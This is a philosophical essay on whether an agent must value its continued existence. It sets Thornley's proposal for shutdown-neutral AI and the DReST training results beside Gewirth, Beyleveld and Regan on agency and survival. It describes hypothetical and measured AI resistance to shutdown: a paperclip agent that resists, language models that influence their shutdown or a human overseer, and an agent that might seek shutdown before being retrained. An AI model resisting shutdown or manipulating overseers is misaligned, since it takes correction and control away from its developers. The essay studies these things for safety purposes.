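A preference gap is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. If she were exactly indifferent, adding chocolate chips to the mint would make her prefer it to the pistachio. But she may still have no preference between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. We can't represent these preferences by giving each flavour a single number, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, and mint with chips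 would need a higher number than plain mint. Thornley concludes that numbers cannot adequately represent these ordinary preferences.

He proposes training agents to have gaps of this kind about how long they last. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between any two of different lengths, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). This gap is much wider than the one between ice creams, because enough raisins in the mint would make Thornley prefer pistachio, whereas no improvement to the longer life would make the agent prefer it.

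Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He argues that this does not imply the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. On his account, a competent agent never treats any length of life as impossible, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind. Resisting shutdown and allowing it therefore both leave every length possible and change only how probable each one is.

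He then argues that a competent agent that has no preference between several results will not pay to change their odds. Suppose an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. Someone with no preference among the flavours on the wheel will not bribe the server a dollar to bias it. Applied to lengths of life, this gives a condition called Neutrality, which says that the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between them. Here is one of Thornley's examples, for an agent that cares only about paperclips:

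| Option | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might operate. Whether that time is short or long, it makes one fewer paperclip if it resists, so it allows shutdown.

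Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in either case you would be better off if you had kept the money, so you should not pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case in which someone asks for ten dollars to protect your parked car. You should probably pay, because you would rather lose ten dollars than come back to a smashed windscreen. But the agent does not prefer a long life with two paperclips to a short life with one, so it has nothing to gain by changing the odds of shutdown. This is a good reply to the charge that the agent reasons badly.

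Thorstad is still right that such an agent can be much less useful. In one of his examples, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button and collect for three more. A neutral agent shuts down early half the time, however many coins it could collect by staying on. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants the coins, but it also makes the agent a much better counterexample to the continuation reading than an agent that ignores one particular button.

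A constitutivist might reply that having no preference between two things is different from not valuing them. Someone who cannot choose between a career in music and one in medicine may value both deeply. But she would presumably give up at least a small sum to keep a career she valued from being ruined. A neutral agent would not give up a single paperclip to make a long life more likely. If it values continuing to exist, that value has no effect on what it does to survive.

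An agent that is indifferent to being shut down still values what it needs for its work, as the means reading requires. A paperclip-making agent will look after its machines, because broken machines mean fewer paperclips however long it runs.

Thornley admits that Neutrality does not rule out every kind of resistance. The agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place for it. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful and can expect ten paperclips in a long life, in which case resisting is no longer worse for every length of life. He thinks the agent would then use as few resources as possible to resist, and in his example it raises its chance of surviving by only 0.0001.

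### Planning without caring how long one lasts

Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent works for someone who wants money. It can exploit, which earns \$1 at the first step and nothing later, or invest, which earns nothing at the first step and \$3 at the second if the agent is still running. Investing earns more only if the agent runs long enough to collect the \$3, so Neutrality does not settle the choice.

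Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths of life. It prefers option X to option Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X gives it in a life of length *l*, u_l measures how good that is, and the sum runs over all the possible lengths. In the example, exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It would do so whether a long life had a probability of 0.99 or 0.01.

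The sum only makes sense if a dollar in a short life can be compared with a dollar in a long one. Thornley makes this comparison possible with a method borrowed from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The designers train the agent to be exactly indifferent between a gamble that pays an extra dollar only in a short life and one that pays it only in a long life, with the two lengths equally likely in both gambles. This makes the two dollars count equally, though the designers could choose a different exchange rate.

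The example shows roughly why Neutrality+ follows. If the agent does not mind moving money between a short life and a long one, investing, which gives 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one, is as good as getting 1.5 in each. Getting 1.5 is better than exploiting whether the life is short or long, so by Neutrality the agent chooses to invest. The derivation also requires transitivity, a weak form of the independence axiom, and ordinary expected-utility preferences among gambles that involve only one length of life.

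An agent that is indifferent to being shut down behaves as though it were certain that it could not affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. It can make long-term investments and give up a small gain now for a larger one later, so caring about the future does not require caring about whether one will be there. Its plans resemble the conditional purposes that Regan takes from Williams, such as doing the daily crossword.

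### The money-pump objection

Philosophers have argued that incomplete preferences are irrational because a trader could exploit them with what is called a money pump. Suppose someone prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. She starts with the mint with chips. A trader offers to swap it for pistachio, and she may accept because she has no preference between the two. The trader then offers plain mint for the pistachio, and she may accept for the same reason. She now has something worse than what she started with, and would pay to get the chips back. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its preferences to protect itself, and could then come to prefer a longer life.

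Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. After trading mint with chips for pistachio, it refuses to trade the pistachio for plain mint. Critics say this is irrational because a preference between two options should not depend on past events. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs resolute choice to be possible, which it clearly is.

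That is enough for engineering purposes, but not for a counterexample to constitutivism. If acting commits an agent to complete preferences, an agent with gaps in its preferences might be making a mistake, and the constitutivist could say that its neutrality about continuing is part of that mistake. But resolute choice is not obviously a mistake. Refusing a swap because it would leave you worse off than when you started seems sensible.

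Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows at most that the agent must complete its preferences somehow, not that it must prefer to continue. The agent could prefer shorter lives, or it could be indifferent to length and care only about the average number of paperclips per step. The shutdown-seeking agent already has complete preferences, so this argument gives it no reason to change.

The gaps in the agent's preferences may not matter much in practice either. If a competent agent never treats any length of life as impossible, it only ever actually chooses between gambles that cover the same lengths, and Neutrality+ ranks these by a single number. Thornley therefore says that the agent's preferences will be complete once it is deployed. A trader cannot lead it back to its starting gamble through swaps it strictly prefers, because each of those swaps must raise that number.

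### Training agents to be neutral

Some small systems now behave roughly as POST requires. Their developers train them with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same game many times in a row and gets less reward for the same results if it keeps choosing lives of the same length. Because it cannot remember its earlier choices, it cannot alternate between lengths, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, found that simple agents could learn this in gridworlds (small mazes made of squares).

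*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to neural networks and language models. In one of its gridworlds, the agent has two steps before it is shut down, but it can press a button to get a third. It can reach a coin worth 2 in two steps or one worth 4 in three. An ideal agent presses the button with 50% probability and, either way, collects the most valuable coin it can reach.

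They score agents on two measures. The neutrality score is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choices between lengths of life, which is 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The usefulness score is the expected share of coins that the agent collects out of those available in a life of the length it chose. An agent can therefore get the maximum usefulness score while stopping early half the time, and the expanded version of *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

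The expanded version reports results for gridworld DReST agents trained with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. In mazes they had not seen before, the agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, and 0.74 for usefulness with both. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored at or near 0 for neutrality. The DReST agents were also more useful than the ordinary agents in the new mazes, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, although the ordinary agents did better in the training mazes. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training mazes too closely.

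The researchers also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad option for a short life, and a good and a bad option for a long one. On 500 problems about new kinds of tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long life fell from 0.995 before training to 0.487 afterwards, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. After training, both models were neutral about length but almost never chose a bad option.

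A more demanding test offered the models a chance to influence when they would be shut down. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score in a life of any given length, as resisting does in the paperclip example. The models had not trained on problems like these. The results were:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Share of problems where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
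|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.594 → 0.006 |
| Llama | 0.418 → 0.227 | 0.530 → 0.000 |

This is good evidence that the training generalised, because a model that had only become more random would have moved towards 0.5. The result is still some way from Neutrality, which requires a probability of zero. In an earlier experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and training similarly reduced how often it did so, from 91% to 47%.

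The control experiments suggest that the two models learned different things. When influencing shutdown gave a better score at every length, Qwen favoured it, as a neutral agent should. When influencing shutdown made no difference to the score at any length, Qwen was close to indifferent. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so gave a better score at every length. It may have learned something closer to a rule against interfering with shutdown, which is useful for safety but different from neutrality.

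These experiments show that developers can train a system to pursue goals skilfully however long it runs, and to be roughly neutral about how long that is. If agency requires only the skilful pursuit of goals, this is evidence that an agent need not value its continued agency. The evidence is weaker for more powerful agents, because the gridworlds are tiny and the researchers tested the language models by reading the probabilities they gave to labelled options, rather than giving them long tasks in which they could actually have resisted shutdown.

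We can conclude much less from the results about agency in a more demanding sense. On Thornley's definition, a system that chooses at random between a short life and a long one has no preference between them, but he uses "preference" as a technical term and does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour. The training rewarded random choice, so a model might choose at random without having any attitude to being shut down. If agency requires reflecting on one's goals and endorsing them, someone would still have to show that a system can do this while remaining neutral about whether it continues to exist.

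## Gewirth's argument that an agent must value freedom and well-being

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth bases his moral theory in *Reason and Morality* (1978) on the observation that people must value the abilities they need to achieve their purposes. Similarly, a machine that wants to be shut down must look after the abilities it needs to bring that about. Gewirth also counts life among the goods that every agent must value, so his argument seems to cover continued agency too. An agent whose only purpose is to be shut down is a good test of whether it does.

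### The first stage

The first stage of the argument has three premises and a conclusion, which any agent can go through for herself:

1. I act for a purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to act at all, or to act with much chance of success.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

The first premise covers behaviour that the agent controls by her own choice and directs at some goal, so a sneeze does not count. In the second premise, "good" means only that the agent thinks the purpose worth achieving, by whatever standard she uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a burglar and a hedonist who eats and drinks as much as he can, knowing that it will harm him. Neither has to think his purpose moral or even sensible. A shutdown-seeking agent easily meets this condition because it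 ranks being off above being on and works to be off for that reason.

In the third premise, freedom means that the agent controls her behaviour by her own informed and unforced choice. She lacks it if other people coerce or deceive her, or if an addiction controls her behaviour. Gewirth divides well-being into three levels. Basic well-being includes life, health and mental equilibrium, along with the food and shelter that sustain them. Nonsubtractive well-being is whatever keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed or slandered. Additive well-being is whatever expands them, such as education, income and self-esteem. Gewirth thinks that a mountaineer and a tomato grower both need freedom and well-being, even though they need different equipment. His followers call freedom and well-being the generic conditions of agency.

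Gewirth's conclusion that an agent must value its freedom and well-being follows if an agent who values an end must also value what the end requires. The conclusion has no time limit, but the premises support it only while the agent has something to do. This makes little difference to a baker, who needs her health to bake tomorrow and the day after, but it matters for an agent that has one thing to do and will then be shut down.

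### What "must" means here

Gewirth argues that an agent, because she acts, must accept from her own point of view that freedom and well-being are good. He does not try to prove that they are good, and he calls conclusions about what an agent must accept dialectically necessary. Deryck Beyleveld, a philosopher who has spent much of his career defending the argument, explains in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* that a judgement is dialectically necessary for me if rejecting it would show that I don't understand what it is to be an agent, and so would implicitly deny that I am one.

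A man might say he is trying to get to Leeds but see no reason to take a train, a car or anything else that would get him there. He hasn't grasped what trying is, but he is still an agent. Beyleveld's definition allows for this, because an agent can fail to do what is dialectically necessary for it. Beyleveld uses the same point against Enoch's shmagent objection in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, where he argues that the norms of agency come from understanding what an agent is. Someone who rejects them has therefore misunderstood herself but is still an agent. So a machine that ignored these norms out of confusion would not refute Gewirth.

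Gewirth builds the rest of his theory on the first stage. He argues that an agent who must have freedom and well-being must also claim a right to them. He then argues that she must grant the same right to every other agent, because she claims it only on the ground that she is an agent with purposes. This leads to his Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect everyone's rights to freedom and well-being.

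### Where the argument assumes a future

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth restates the argument in reply to critics. The agent starts by accepting "I must have freedom and well-being". If she then denied that she had a right to them, she would have to accept that other people may take them away, and therefore that she may be without them. This contradicts her starting claim.

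A shutdown-seeking agent can avoid the contradiction because it accepts the first statement only about the time before its shutdown. If it seeks shutdown at noon, it can consistently hold that it must have its abilities until noon and may lack them afterwards, as it wants to. Gewirth gets his contradiction only if the two statements are about the same time.

Gewirth comes closer to the shutdown case when he imagines an agent whose life is threatened and who can avoid the threat only by taking a particular step. He says that the agent must accept that he ought to take it, because he is committed to maintaining his basic well-being. The agent could refuse only if he were not even minimally rational or "conatively normal", which seems to mean having the usual sort of wants. Now suppose that a user is about to switch off a shutdown-seeking machine, which could stop her but has no reason to. The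 machine's wants are unusual but not contradictory. If normal wants include wanting to stay alive, then Gewirth has assumed, rather than derived, that agents value their continued agency.

Gewirth, however, is discussing a prudent person who rejects morality, and it is reasonable to assume that such a person wants to survive. He also says that the conditions of agency support the agent's claim as long as the agent "intends to continue to be one". With that qualification, this part of the argument does not apply to a shutdown-seeking agent.

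### Gewirth on suicide

According to Regan, Gewirth treats suicide as permissible in *Reason and Morality* but argues that even a person who wants to die must value some of her agency. She is still making a choice and may have to act on it, so she needs the capacity to act and freedom from interference. Regan agrees. He points out that some people who are competent to choose would like to die but cannot get help and lack the physical capacity to end their own lives, which clearly matters to them.

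One could try to combine Gewirth's two claims by supposing that every agent must value her own life for its own sake, though other considerations can outweigh that value. A person who wanted to die would then always have some reason to live, and a weak form of the continuation reading would still hold. Regan rejects this interpretation because it would make suicide for a trivial reason wrong, and he finds no such restriction in the book. He concludes that Gewirth cannot hold that an agent must value her life for itself.

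Some evidence counts against Regan, however. Beyleveld notes that elsewhere in *Reason and Morality* Gewirth entertains strict duties to oneself. The Principle of Generic Consistency also requires agents to act in accord with the rights of other people "as well as of yourself". If I owe it to myself to respect my own right to life, then my willingness to die may not release me from that duty. Beyleveld thinks Gewirth was mistaken here, and his own version of the argument includes no such duty.

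### Secure the means or give up the end

Beyleveld first published his reconstruction in 1991, with Gewirth's endorsement. It starts from the principle of hypothetical imperatives: if I need something for my purpose, I ought to get it or give up the purpose. For example, if I need a ticket for the last ferry and won't buy one, I should stop planning to spend the night on the island. Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, argues that the principle is dialectically necessary, because someone who rejects it doesn't understand that acting means doing one thing in order to bring about another. It is not true by definition that agents follow the principle, and many people break it.

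The next step is to apply the rule to the generic conditions of agency. If I choose to stay at home, I no longer need to buy a ticket, but I still need the generic conditions, because I need them for any plan. Beyleveld concludes that an agent ought to defend its generic conditions of agency unless it is willing to suffer damage to its ability to act. He speaks of damage, and not just of ceasing to be an agent, because an agent that loses some of the conditions, such as someone with bad information, can still act, but less successfully.

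The word "unless" comes from the original rule, which always allowed the agent to give up the purpose, and was not added later to deal with awkward cases such as suicide. Since every purpose needs the generic conditions, an agent that won't defend them has to be ready to give up acting well, or acting at all.

A shutdown-seeking agent satisfies the requirement in a slightly different way. Its purpose is to lose the generic conditions, so it does not give up that purpose when it loses them. A rule about means cannot require an agent to keep the means once it has achieved the end, so the agent still complies with the rule.

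### Applying the clause to machines

Suppose a shutdown-seeking agent has to work for ten steps to earn access to its shutdown button. At the third step, a fault begins to corrupt its memory. The fault would leave the agent running but unable to finish the work, so the agent is not willing to suffer this damage and ought to repair the memory. Now suppose that at the third step a user instead offers to switch it off for good. The agent would lose all its generic conditions at once, a much greater loss than some corrupted memory, but it is willing to suffer this loss, so it may accept.

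Beyleveld, replying to Bernard Williams, draws a distinction that explains why these two verdicts are consistent. An agent "in proactive mode" is acting or intending to act. It ought to defend its generic conditions, whether or not it cares about this requirement. An agent "per se" is merely able to act, and nothing requires it to keep acting. The shutdown-seeking agent is in proactive mode while it works for access to the button, so it has to protect its memory. But being an agent does not require it to stay on afterwards.

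Shutdown-indifferent agents are a harder case, because Beyleveld words the clause in several ways that he treats as equivalent. In one version, an agent is excused from defending its generic conditions if it is willing to suffer the damage; in another, if it does not want to go on being an agent. Thornley's neutral agent, which would not give up a single paperclip to make a long life more likely, clearly meets the second condition. It less clearly meets the first, since it does not seek or welcome shutdown.

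In a third version, the agent has to oppose only interference that is against its will, which Beyleveld explains as its will to be or remain an agent. A neutral agent has no such will. The three versions therefore agree if being willing to suffer damage just means not being opposed to it. On that interpretation, the clause exempts the neutral agent too, though the agent must still look after the machines that make its paperclips.

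### Kant's duty to preserve oneself

Kant would not excuse either agent. His Formula of Humanity requires us always to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. He takes this to forbid people to maim or kill themselves, except in special cases such as saving a life. In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant’s Maxim of Reason*, Beyleveld restates the ban in Gewirth's terms: nobody may damage any agent's generic conditions, including their own, for an end they happen to have, except to protect some agent's generic conditions.

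A shutdown-seeking agent does what this forbids, since being off is an end it merely happens to have. The exception for protecting others would not apply even if its shutdown kept people safe, because safety is its designers' reason for giving it the goal, while the agent presses the button only to be off. An AI that shut itself down because it discovered it was about to hurt someone would have a better claim to the exception.

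Kant and Beyleveld disagree because they start from different premises. Kant holds that rational nature exists as an end in itself, and that every rational being must see its own existence this way. Beyleveld starts from the rule about means and ends, under which an agent's existence matters only as far as its purposes require it.

Beyleveld also argues that the Formula of Humanity cannot support Kant's ban. If an agent's humanity is its material existence as an agent, the formula lets the agent use that existence for whatever purposes it chooses. If its humanity is instead its status as a chooser of ends, the agent is unable to treat that status merely as a means, because it has chosen whatever it voluntarily does to itself.

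The second half of this argument is too quick. Someone who voluntarily sold himself into slavery would be exercising his power of choice. We could still say that he had failed to respect it, but only if we thought it mattered apart from the particular choices people make with it. Kant believed this, but it does not follow from the fact that an agent needs the means to its ends.

On Beyleveld's version of the moral principle, an agent's only strict duty to itself is to obey the principle. Damaging itself is wrong only if this disproportionately damages other agents against their will. For example, it would be wrong for a shutdown-seeking AI running a hospital's ventilators to simply switch itself off, but only because of its duty to the patients.

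### Whether the clause gives the point away

Beyleveld's requirement that agents defend their agency unless they are willing to lose it does rule something out, although the exception may seem to leave it empty. Suppose that a pianist wants to go on performing but leaves a wrist injury untreated because the clinic is a long way off. She is not willing to lose the use of her hand, so she is doing what the requirement forbids.

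Still, this is much weaker than the claim that every agent must value its freedom and well-being for as long as it could have them, as Beyleveld acknowledges. Williams had objected that if I have a right to my freedom because I necessarily want it, I should also have a right to succeed in all my particular projects, which I want just as much. Beyleveld replies that agents necessarily want the purposes they have chosen and *ought* to want the generic conditions for the sake of those purposes, but do not necessarily want those conditions. He adds that an agent may not want to remain an agent for its own sake, and that its purpose "might merely be to end my life".

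With this clause, Beyleveld rescues the argument from the shutdown-seeking agent by conceding that valuing continued agency is optional. He had good reason to concede this, because otherwise he would have no answer to Williams. The concession also fits Gewirth's view that suicide is permissible. It leaves the means reading, stated as the norm that while an agent has a purpose, it ought to protect what the purpose requires.

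Beyleveld does think that every agent must value one thing that is not a means to its purposes, namely its power of choice, because a purpose is the agent's own only if the agent has chosen it. This does not support the continuation reading, because an agent has the power of choice whenever it chooses anything. It does not have to pursue that power as a further goal, and it can choose to stop being an agent. Similarly, a committee's vote to dissolve itself counts only because the committee has the authority to hold the vote, but having that authority is no reason to go on meeting.

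A recent defence of Gewirth, Bauhn's *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), relies much more heavily on the agent's future. Bauhn asks why an agent should claim the goods that all agents need rather than only those her own projects require. Someone who wants to climb the Matterhorn, for example, might prefer a right to a personal trainer. Bauhn answers that a prudent agent knows her purposes may change and wants to be able to achieve the later ones too, so she will want to protect her general capacity to act for the rest of her life. He supports this with Aristotle's idea that prudence concerns the good life as a whole.

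This is sensible advice for a twenty-five-year-old, who will probably want things at fifty that she can't now imagine. But a shutdown-seeking agent doesn't expect to have later purposes. If it learned that its developers might retrain it to want something else, it would have reason to get itself shut down first, because it might not seek shutdown after retraining. Bauhn could call such an agent imprudent, but his argument would then apply only to prudent agents, and Gewirth set out to show what every agent must value.

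The concession also makes the list of necessary goods less uniform than Gewirth wanted. Beyleveld counts something as a generic condition if lacking it would reduce an agent's ability to act, either immediately or eventually. Food is an example of the second kind, because a person can miss a meal and still act. An agent that will be off in a minute needs electricity and a working memory for that minute, but it does not need goods whose absence would matter only later, such as education and income, which make sense as necessary goods for someone with decades of unknown projects ahead of her.

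## Regan's two counterexamples to Gewirth

Beyleveld uses a clause in a general principle to exempt an agent from valuing its continued agency. Regan instead considers two particular people. Joan wants to be dead, and Zeke worships the god Baal but does not mind how long he lives. If Gewirth's argument holds for every agent, it must hold for Joan and Zeke.

Regan admires Gewirth for starting with an agent who has a definite purpose and thinks it good, unlike John Rawls, whose theory of justice starts with people who don't know what they value. But he objects that Gewirth then ignores what the purpose is, and concludes that every agent must value the same long list of goods. Regan thinks that what an agent must value depends on exactly what she wants.

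### Joan

Joan is alive and wants to be dead, which Regan calls a sad but not very unusual purpose. Gewirth and Regan agree that she must value the capacities that would let her bring about her death.

Joan has those capacities only because she is alive, but Regan argues that she need not value being alive in any way, even as a means to those capacities or a condition of having them. If she were not alive, she would be dead, and being dead is all she wanted.

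Her case blocks an inference that looks harmless:

1. A values X.
2. Y is necessary for A's acting to achieve X.
3. So A must value Y, at least in some subsidiary way.

If X is Joan's being dead and Y is her being alive, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

The inference also fails in cases that have nothing to do with death. Suppose a man wants to be rid of his mortgage. His contract has a clause that lets him pay extra each month without a penalty, and he values the clause because it gets him out of debt sooner. He has the clause only because he has a mortgage. But he does not value having the mortgage, even as a means to paying it off, and he would be delighted if the bank cancelled the loan and the clause tomorrow.

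The inference usually seems sound because people usually can't achieve a goal when a condition for it is missing. A woman who wants to walk to the top of a hill needs her boots, and without them she stays at the bottom. Joan and the man with the mortgage are different because the absence of the condition would itself give them what they want. Beyleveld does not need the faulty inference, since his principle about means lets an agent give up the purpose instead of taking the means, and Joan has no purpose left to pursue once she is dead.

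None of this makes Joan's capacities worthless to her. Suppose that a shutdown-seeking agent gives being off a value of 1. While it is on and able to act, it has a 0.95 chance of getting itself shut down. If a fault leaves it on but unable to act, the chance falls to 0.2. Losing its abilities while staying on would therefore lower its expected value by 0.75, but losing them by being shut down would raise it by 0.05. Gewirth can fairly say that such an agent values its agency, but the agent does so only on the condition that it is running, and it would prefer to be off.

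### Wanting a state and wanting an act

Regan notices that "Joan wants to be dead" and "Joan wants to commit suicide" can describe different purposes. In the first case, her goal is a state, and she does not care how it comes about. In the second, she might want, for its own sake, to cause her death through her own action. A fatal accident would then defeat her goal, because she would not have caused her death herself. With this goal, she must value being alive, at least for the present. Similarly, if the man with the mortgage wants the satisfaction of paying it off himself, the bank would defeat his goal by cancelling the debt.

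The distinction matters for machines because developers could aim at one of these goals and get another. An agent might want to be off, to press its shutdown button, or to bring about its own shutdown. These goals lead to different behaviour when something unusual happens:

| What the agent wants for its own sake | A power cut is about to end its run | The button no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| To be off | It has no reason to prevent the power cut | It looks for another way to stop |
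| To press the button | It tries to keep running until it has pressed | It presses anyway and is satisfied |
| To bring about its own shutdown | It tries to keep running until it can stop itself | It looks for another way to stop itself |

The last of these agents would have a reason to resist a technician who was about to switch it off, because the technician would then bring about the shutdown instead of the agent.

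Rewarding an AI for pressing its button, as Goldstein and Robinson suggest, would not distinguish between these three agents, because all of them would press it in ordinary training. The developers would have to add episodes in which the power fails or a person ends the run, and reward those endings too. For an AI that has come to care about the button, Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the shutdown goal deeper into the learning process, for example with the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. That would favour a state goal, because negative rewards stop accumulating however the run ends. Similarly, Regan is willing to grant that every human being wants to avoid severe pain, but he points out that this commits nobody to being alive, since the dead are not in pain.

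Gewirth's agent acts for a purpose, but most purposes don't include a wish to achieve them oneself. A woman who wants a letter to reach her bank is usually content if a neighbour posts it. So the inference can't be saved by treating every purpose as a wish to act. Even an act goal gives the agent a reason to stay alive only until the act is done, so it would not support the continuation reading.

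### How far Joan resembles the machine

Regan's argument about Joan depends on death being permanent. Once she dies, her goal is met for good. A machine can be restarted, so one that wants to stay off for good may value running for another hour as a means of preventing a restart. Joan cannot value being alive in this way. A machine that wants only to be shut down once is closer to Joan.

Joan's motives also leave room for a reply, because Regan does not explain why she wants to be dead. People usually want this because of something else, such as suffering they see no other way to end, and many of them would value their future if the suffering could stop. A constitutivist could say that Joan still values her agency and has merely lost hope of using it well. This reply does not work for a machine whose final goal is to be off, because it does not want shutdown as an escape from anything. Joan's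 case is stronger in another respect, since nobody doubts that she is an agent.

### Zeke

Zeke's sole purpose is to glorify Baal by performing the rituals Baal has commanded. To do this, he seems to need his life, the psychological capacity to choose to worship Baal, and freedom from interference with his worship. Regan accepts this list only provisionally, and first removes Zeke's life from it.

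Regan uses Williams's distinction between projects that are worth staying alive for, such as giving one's children a good start in life, and conditional ones, such as the daily crossword. In his golfing example, breaking 100 is a conditional project for most players, but anyone with a serious chance of breaking 70 would want to live to do it. Gorman (2016), writing on Williams, gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, a desire that gives one no reason to live that long.

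Zeke's worship could be conditional in this way. Perhaps Baal commands people to worship while they are alive and says nothing about prolonging their lives. Zeke then has no reason to value his life. He still has a reason to eat properly, because a starving man performs rituals badly. Eating will also keep him alive, but as a side effect and not as his reason for eating.

Regan sees nothing in the ordinary idea of agency to rule Zeke out as a possible agent, even though most people have at least one unconditional project. The ordinary idea does not require an agent to have more than one final purpose, or to have any that are unconditional.

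Zeke can closely resemble the agents Thornley hopes to build, which do their work and leave the shutdown button alone. Regan adds in a note that Baal might forbid suicide, and that Zeke could obey while remaining quite indifferent to dying or being killed. Because Zeke is indifferent to every way of dying, he is more like Thornley's neutral agent, which never gives up anything to change its odds of a longer life, than like an agent that ignores only one button. But if he refrains from suicide because of Baal's ban, he is following a rule, whereas the neutral agent has no preference that such a rule would restrain.

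A more serious difference appears when something threatens Zeke's worship. Suppose his purpose is to make the sentence "If I am alive today, I perform the rituals" true of every day. He then learns that he will go to prison next month, where he will be unable to perform them. If he dies first, the sentence will be true of every later day because he will not be alive, so he would have a reason to prefer an early death. Similarly, a man who wants to answer every letter he receives could succeed by moving house without leaving an address, so that he receives none.

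Thornley's neutral agent does not have this problem, because it has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers a long life with all the rituals to an equally long life with some missing, but it does not prefer a perfect short life to an imperfect long one. Zeke's purpose could work like this too. Regan does not need to decide whether it does, because Zeke has no need to value his life either way. The difference matters to an engineer, though, because an agent that did prefer the perfect short life would look indifferent to shutdown until its work began to go badly, and would then seek it.

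Regan also suggests that Zeke might expect to join Baal in paradise after his death. This makes his attitude easier to understand but weakens the comparison, because Zeke would then not be indifferent to whether he has a future.

### Whether an agent must value freedom in general

Regan's main target is Gewirth's claim about freedom. Zeke needs to be free to worship Baal, but Gewirth wants him to value a much wider freedom, one that would also serve a worshipper of the rival god Marduk, because Gewirth wants all agents to claim the same goods. Regan expects Gewirth to answer, as Beyleveld does on his behalf, that freedom is a general capacity and can't be divided into separate freedoms for separate purposes. On that view, Zeke would already be valuing the freedom to worship Marduk by valuing his freedom to worship Baal.

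This is not true of legal freedom, since many laws have permitted the worship of one god and forbidden the worship of another.

The reply is more plausible for the inner capacity to choose. Perhaps there is a single ability to get oneself to do what one thinks good, and Zeke uses it for Baal while his neighbour uses it for Marduk. Regan argues that this ability is hard to find. If it includes Zeke's dispositions, it differs from his neighbour's, because a disposition to worship Baal is no help in worshipping Marduk. If it leaves them out, all that remains is that people do what they are disposed to do when nothing prevents them. Regan thinks this is close to a truth of logic and doubts that it gives Zeke anything to value.

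Regan admits this argument is not conclusive, and there does seem to be something in between. If Zeke can make himself get up before dawn for Baal, he could probably do it for Marduk. Zeke also needs patience, memory and attention, which serve many purposes.

His other argument is harder to answer. Suppose Baal cares only that certain bodies make certain movements at certain times. Zeke would then be content if Baal's priests controlled his movements through electrodes in his brain, or if he had an irresistible compulsion to perform the rituals. He might even prefer this, because a free man can be lazy or change his mind. At most, he needs to want to be able to choose Baal if nothing is controlling him. If Baal instead wants worshippers who choose him freely, Zeke must value whatever freedom Baal has in mind, but that freedom could still be narrow. Baal might not mind if his worshippers had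 an irresistible aversion to Dagon, a god Baal thinks no decent person could choose to worship.

Gewirth could object that Zeke would stop being an agent under such a compulsion. Regan agrees but replies that Zeke might not care. Being an agent now does not commit Zeke to valuing his future agency if he could worship Baal just as well without it. This reply bears more directly on the continuation reading than the argument about Zeke's life does, because here Zeke would lose only his agency and go on living. A shutdown-seeking agent could likewise not care about remaining an agent if a timer were certain to switch it off without any choice on its part.

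Regan's view also explains why some shutdown-seeking agents would need many abilities and others hardly any. An agent next to its shutdown button only needs to be able to press it. If people make the agent earn access to the button by translating contracts one day and repairing software the next, it needs many abilities, but only while access depends on such work.

Gewirth might still be right that freedom is a single general capacity. But a capacity is general because of the range of purposes it serves, which doesn't determine how long an agent must want to have it. Joan could value a capacity that would serve any purpose and want it only until this evening.

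### Whether an agent must care about its later purposes

Gewirth also holds that a person claims freedom and well-being as both a present and a prospective agent. In his reply to critics, he says an agent needs noninterference from others for the sake of "his continuing to be at least a prospective agent capable of achieving his purposes". Since those purposes may change, the agent seems to need abilities that would serve whatever she comes to want.

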